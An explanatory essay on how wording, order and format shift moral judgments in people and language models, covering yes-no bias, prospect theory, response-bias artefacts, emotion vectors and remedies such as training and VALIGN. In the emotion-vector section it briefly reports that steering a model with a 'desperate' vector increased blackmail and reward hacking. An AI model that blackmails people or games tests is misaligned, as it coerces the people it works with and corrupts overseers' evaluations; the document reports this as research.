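Moral judgments should change when the act itself changes, but those of all four models in Schröder and colleagues' study changed less than people's did. GPT-4o-mini's changed least, yet it was also one of the most framing-sensitive models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. A model can therefore be more sensitive than people to irrelevant wording while being less sensitive to wording that changes the act.

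### Models released in 2026

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* is the closest thing to a matched test of 2026 models. It covers ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 23 configurations. It uses 20 dilemmas from the materials that Cheung and colleagues gave to people, 19 of them with the story word for word. But the models answered new questions, in pairs such as "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" followed by the same course of action.

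Suppose $g$ is the share of answers that support a course when "yes" supports it, minus the share when "no" does. A model without a yes–no bias has $g=0$, and one that always answers "no" has $g=-1$. The overall share of "no" answers is

$$\frac{1-g}{2}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the largest gap, at −0.91 with reasoning turned off, which means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whichever way the question was worded. The gap was calculated from only 43% of the planned sets of answers, because the rest contained at least one reply that the scoring rules couldn't parse. Turning reasoning on shrank the gap by 0.70.

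The newer models in the study had much smaller gaps on the same measure. GPT-5.6 Luna's was −0.08 without reasoning, which could be chance, and Claude Sonnet 5's was +0.07 or +0.12 depending on the setting. These are close to people's 4.6-point gap in the everyday dilemmas, but the two sets of dilemmas differ.

A small gap under one format doesn't guarantee a small gap under another. When the prompt replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter meant which, Luna supported a course of action 42 points more often if supporting it meant giving the affirmative answer. A further test replaced the single changed verb with two complete questions about opposite actions, in the style Cheung and colleagues had used with people. Luna's preference for the affirmative answer then fell to between 7 and 13 points, and the intervals included zero. Whether Luna appears steadier than people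 therefore depends on the format.

The study's only human data are the shares of people who chose each course in the original experiments, which it includes as context. The models' ordering of the dilemmas moderately matched people's, though Gemini 3 Flash reversed it on several dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Agreement on the ordering doesn't show whether people would be as consistent as the models when the question changes. To find out, a human sample would have to answer the same "approve" and "oppose" pairs, and nobody seems to have run that experiment yet.

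## Causes and remedies in people and in models

In the disease problem, a person might switch programmes because deaths upset them more than survivors do, while a model might switch because it tends to choose the option labelled "B". Presenting the options in both orders would reveal the model's tendency but would not help the person. The cause of a shift therefore affects which remedy could work, and sometimes whether the shift is a mistake.

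### Why wording moves people

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life adds less value than the one before, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, while "400 people will die" suggests one at which nobody does. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives, and that losses weigh $\lambda$ times as much as gains. Then

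$$\text{saved: }\ \sqrt{200}\approx14.1\;>\;\tfrac13\sqrt{600}\approx8.2,$$

$$\text{lost: }\ -\lambda\sqrt{400}=-20\lambda\;<\;-\tfrac23\lambda\sqrt{600}\approx-16.3\lambda.$$

The certain programme looks better under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Since $\lambda$ multiplies both options in the second comparison, the extra weight on losses doesn't affect the choice. The preference reverses entirely because each further life counts for less. The extra weight can matter when there is no gamble, as in an example from *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026). Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing.

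Prospect theory predicts that the framing effect will persist even when readers know the numbers are exact. It also implies that the effect is an error, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on the reader's reference point.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have a more charitable explanation, and their *Framing Effects and Rationality* includes the disease problem among its examples. On their account, a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions reveals information. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with ground beef, which people rate more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasanter associations, but "75% lean" may also imply that beef is typically less lean, and a shopper who draws this inference is using real information. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) make the general point that the two descriptions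 are logically equivalent but not equally informative.

A framing effect is not an error when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the wording reflects it. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a physician who describes a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse. If this explains the effect, it should vanish once readers know that a coin toss chose the wording, whereas prospect theory predicts that it should survive.

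In an experiment, however, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the programmes. Participants who read something into it are reasoning sensibly from a false assumption, but their verdicts still depend on the random assignment and so remain poor evidence about which programme is right.

### Why the order of cases moves people

The simplest explanation of the trolley results is that people want to be consistent. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that people see the two cases as alike, notice that their verdicts differ, and revise the one they find harder to defend. If they are right, the second verdict should move towards the first, and only among people who think the cases are alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024) reply in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that Kumar and Campbell offer no evidence for this, and that the experiments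 they cite didn't investigate it.

Rehren and Blunden point to two rival explanations. Horne, Powell and Spino present evidence that people update their beliefs unevenly, learning more from one case than from the other. Wiegmann and Waldmann think that people carry over the causal structure of the first case. For instance, someone who has just pictured a man's body stopping a trolley may then picture the death on the side track as part of the rescue. If so, the effect should depend on how easily the structure of one case maps onto the other, regardless of what the participant thinks about consistency.

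Updating on an earlier case can be reasonable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, examine the argument that order effects make intuitive judgments unreliable. They find that the principle behind it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the experiments support the argument's observation, but the principle is false. On the second, the experiments support the observation only weakly, and the principle would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception.

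Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, helps to show what is at stake. It implies order independence, the property that Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, says most research on updating has focused on. If $H$ is a moral principle and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are what someone learns from two cases, then

$$P(H\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2)},$$

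which is the same whichever case comes first. But Bayes' rule does not require a belief to stay the same between the first case and the second. The trolley ratings compare people who judged Switch before they had read Push with people who had already read it. The second group had more to go on, so a difference between the groups doesn't violate order independence.

Asking a question after people have read both cases is a proper test of whether an order effect is a mistake, because by then everyone has seen the same cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect in this way, and in 2012 the answers differed by 16 points depending on the order of the cases. This is the clearest evidence of a mistake, but also the least secure, because the 2015 experiment didn't reproduce the gap.

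Reasonable updating still can't fully explain the order effects. Most of the philosophers tested in 2015 already knew the trolley problem, so reading Push should have taught them little, yet order affected them as much as the others. The consistency explanation appeals to a sound principle, treating like cases alike, but that principle doesn't determine which verdict to give up, and the order of the cases shouldn't either.

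How serious order effects are depends partly on how large they are. Rehren and Blunden note that in the 2012 experiment, reading Push first moved ratings of Switch by half a point, less than a tenth of the scale. They use this to argue against the claim that moral reasoning drives large changes of opinion, but the small shift also weakens the charge that moral intuitions are unreliable.

### Preferred answers and the artefact argument

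A preference for certain positions or labels has the most direct support among the explanations of these effects in models. When Oh and Demberg swapped the labels or the texts, the models' answers changed, so the presentation caused the change. The swaps don't show where the preference comes from.

The largest study of such preferences concerns personality and attitudes to risk, not morals. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave questionnaires and choice tasks to 56 models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Many psychological questionnaires mix items where agreement raises the score for a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with items where agreement lowers it, such as "I keep my cool".

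If $F$ is a respondent's average answer to the first kind, $R$ the average answer to the second, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, then the trait and the response bias are

$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(F-R),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(F+R)-m.$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier who answers 5 to items that affirm worry and 1 to items that deny it has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A respondent who answers 4 to everything has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire contained only items that affirm worry, that respondent would look like a mild worrier. The four questions about the job separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no" in the same way.

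$F$ and $R$ were negatively correlated across 20,993 people (−0.69 to −0.82 on the five personality traits) but positively correlated across the models (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models and 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out didn't reverse any of the correlations.

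The bias also made questionnaires look reliable when they weren't. Researchers usually trust a questionnaire if the answers to its items agree with each other. Across 29 instruments, the models' answers agreed most where nearly all items pointed the same way, and the agreement fell to about zero where half were reversed (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). A researcher could make a model appear cautious or reckless by choosing which items to include.

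These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If every company trained its models to be equally agreeable, trait differences would be tiny and bias would account for most of the remaining variation. The percentages alone are consistent with this explanation, but the rest of the data isn't. Models that shared a strong trait would have high trait scores, and these models clustered near the midpoint.

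A better reply is that 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. By Meyer and colleagues' measure, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, and 0.09 for the average person. "Largely an artefact" describes the small models better than the systems most people use, though even the proprietary models were much more biased than the average person.

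Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "psychological profile" only as shorthand for systematic patterns in a model's questionnaire answers under a standard prompt. This avoids attributing human traits to models, but a fixed tendency to choose high numbers would also produce such a pattern.

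It is unclear whether the argument extends to moral judgments. PaLM 2's apparent preferences among crash victims seem to fit it. But Llama 3.1 70B's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups mostly held when Oh and Demberg changed the format, so not all of its moral answers are artefacts of format.

Meyer and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open but doubt that fine-tuning produced it. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, whereas flattery or a habit of agreeing should push every model the same way. This inference is weak, because Lee and colleagues' models leaned towards "no" in some cases and "yes" in others after fine-tuning by different companies, and Cheung and colleagues traced one model family's "no" bias to fine-tuning. The obvious next step would be to test models from before fine-tuning, which Meyer and colleagues did not do.

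### Training text and stories

A second explanation is that models acquire biases by learning to predict text. Dentella and colleagues argue that human biases affect which words occur together, and that models reproduce the most frequent patterns. If writers tend to mention survival when prospects are good, a model will learn to treat "survival" as a good sign. Sher and McKenzie attribute the same inference to people, and it would sometimes be just as sensible in a model.

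Dentella and colleagues assert this without testing it, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The models in Schröder and colleagues' study gave reworded sentences almost the same ratings as the familiar originals, as the explanation predicts. But Bose's model showed a larger framing gap on an invented story than on the textbook disease problem. A direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how writers use gain and loss wording.

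A third possibility is that a model answers as a character in a story would. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic compare the assistant that users talk to with a character whose lines the model is writing (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

If a model answers as though it were writing a character's lines, that could explain why Shaw and colleagues found shifts in the direction that situationists report for people. It would also explain how a model could have an effect that people lack. Writers believe that bad experiences make people behave badly, and a model trained on their texts would write characters who fit that belief, whether or not it is true.

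The Anthropic researchers offer the comparison as reasoning rather than an experimental result. The best support for it comes from Bose's changes to the prompt, which show that a role can produce or reverse a framing effect, but not that a role causes the effect when the prompt doesn't assign one.

### Representations of emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues intervened inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations, and averaged them for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each, which gave one direction, or "emotion vector", per emotion. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

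To see whether emotion vectors affect choices, researchers asked the model to choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities.

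Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula used in chess, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with a rival would then win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the vectors' effect on misbehaviour. A "desperate" vector increased blackmail and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), and a "calm" vector reduced them.

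These experiments show that the vectors influence choices. It is still conjecture that they also explain the effect of an unpleasant story before a moral question. The vectors track the emotion relevant at one point in the text, not a lasting mood, though the model can still use information from earlier points. To test the idea, an experimenter could place Shaw and colleagues' stories before their dilemmas, check whether the "hostile" or "afraid" vector is active when the model answers, and subtract it. If the stories then no longer shifted the answers, the vector would be part of the cause.

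*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the "emotion" vectors may instead represent situations, such as having few options or being watched, which writers describe in emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the stories may have affected the vectors. The dispute matters less for framing than it seems, because a vector that represents "a situation in which people lash out" could produce the same shift as one that represents an emotion.

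The story and emotion explanations may also be one explanation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with those from stories about other people. A model could use these directions to predict what a character, including the assistant, would do next.

### Training on arguments

The explanations suggest different remedies. If people respond to hints in the wording, the remedy would be to tell them that the wording was random. If they respond to the reference point, it would be to give them both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead. Asking a model each question in both orders corrects the experimenter's average for a position preference, but the model still has the preference. More general remedies have had little or uneven success, including more reflection or expertise in people and instructions to models to ignore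 the context.

Three researchers at Google DeepMind tried training as a remedy in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They took 185 candidate dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both; 156 passed. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, then argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers each time.

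The same model judged every pair of answers in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the winning arguments, which made them more likely. The researchers also tried a remedy without training, putting four worked examples in the prompt. The table gives percentages on three existing tests.

| Version | Option-order flips | Sides with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | Accepts the user's framing | Picks the right moral of a fable |
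|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 45.3 | 5.2 | 56.5 |
| After training | 6.6 | 44.0 | 7.5 | 53.4 |
| Four chosen examples, no training | 2.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | – |
| Four random examples, no training | 4.3 | 48.8 | – | – |

Training more than halved the option-order flips. The trained model used "must" and "should" more often, and gave hedged advice in 6.2% of replies, down from 25.5%. But it sided with narrators about as much as before, did slightly worse on the fables, and more often accepted the user's framing, taking their description of a problem for granted. The evaluated model scored its own acceptance of framing, but there was also an increase, of 4.3 points, when a larger model re-scored the replies.

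The drop in flips could come entirely from the model giving its favoured verdict more consistently, rather than from the order mattering less. The researchers ran the tests at a temperature of 0.7, so some flips would occur even with identical prompts. Suppose the order has no effect and the model gives its favoured verdict 92% of the time on every dilemma. Two answers would then differ in about 15% of pairs. If training raised the 92% to 97%, they would differ in about 6%. Repeating the same order would show how much of the drop comes from greater consistency.

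The model's judgments of arguments written by people also suggest that training didn't cure the sensitivity. Its preference reversed with the order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. The worked examples fit this idea, because they reduced flips the most and also raised acceptance of the user's framing the most, to 29.0%. They also made the model call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. The idea is still a guess, and the study covers one small model with a single run per setting, though two variants of the training gave the same pattern.

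### Anchoring a model to its values

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sensitivity to wording without training. They built a test from moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas, and reworded each in three ways. The first emphasised different values, the second stressed short-term or long-term consequences, and the third described an option more vividly. The rewordings usually favoured the option the model had first rejected.

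Their remedy, VALIGN, has three parts:

- The prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it.
- The researchers ask the model what values it bases decisions on, record its activations $h$, and add the resulting direction $\hat w$ whenever it faces a dilemma.
- They find the four directions $\hat v_i$ along which time and vividness wording change the activations most, and remove them.

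The last two steps give

$$h'=h^*-\sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot\hat v_i)\,\hat v_i,\qquad h^*=h+\alpha\hat w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives flip rates in percent. The third column shows how often a plain paraphrase changed the verdict.

| Model | Rewording | Paraphrase only | Reworded | Reworded, with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | values | 18.0 | 39.9 | 12.8 |
| | time | 23.3 | 30.2 | 13.3 |
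| | vividness | 18.5 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B | values | 21.4 | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| | time | 15.9 | 23.0 | 16.8 |
| | vividness | 11.3 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | values | 21.5 | 47.2 | 32.5 |
| | time | 19.8 | 37.9 | 19.5 |
| | vividness | 14.0 | 14.0 | 11.3 |

VALIGN lowered every flip rate, but much more in Llama than in Mistral. Vivid wording flipped no more verdicts than paraphrasing did, so there was little framing effect to remove. With VALIGN, Llama's flip rates fell below the rate that paraphrasing alone had caused without it, which suggests that the method made the model steadier in general, perhaps by making it more decisive.

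The researchers tested the Llama version of the remedy with one part left out at a time. When they did not remove the four directions, time wording flipped 45.6% of verdicts, more than with no remedy. Without the value direction, time wording flipped 12.5%, slightly fewer than with the complete method, although that direction did help against value wording. The projection therefore works against the kinds of wording the researchers used to construct it, and it may do little against others.

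Hwang and colleagues also tested three existing remedies, including step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to be objective, and all three raised the flip rates. With one remedy, the rates were 51 to 53% in all three models, about what guessing between two options would give, so it may have made the answers more random instead of making the models more sensitive to wording.

Some of the changes in judgment they prevented may have been reasonable. One rewording turned "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who would remove the first post and leave the second online is responding to a difference in the post itself. The method also needs to be tested on changes that should affect the judgment, like the stakes Sauter and Schirmer added.

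### Is less bias better?

Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should remove such biases at all. They doubt the assumption behind this effort that biases only harm judgment, since many are shortcuts that work well in most circumstances. They also doubt its assumption that a model without biases would be neutral.

Dentella and colleagues give the example of a driverless car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will stay on course, but neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. Correcting the bias therefore means choosing an outcome, and people who trust machines too readily may take the corrected model for an impartial one. The paper suggests that developers could instead keep the biases that work well in practice, though somebody would have to decide what counts as working well, and the answer varies between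 contexts.

The argument is strong for omission bias, where the right answer depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. It is weaker for sensitivity to presentation, because invariance only requires the same verdict on equivalent versions of a case, whichever verdict that is. In practice a remedy still leads to a particular verdict, and the Gemma model became more consistent without doing any better on other tests.

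Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including the yes–no bias. That seems a mistake, because preferring "no" or the letter "B" regardless of the question helps no one in any context. Sensitivity to gain and loss wording is harder to judge. A model that ignored such wording completely would treat the two disease programmes alike, but it would also miss what a physician implies by mentioning survival first.
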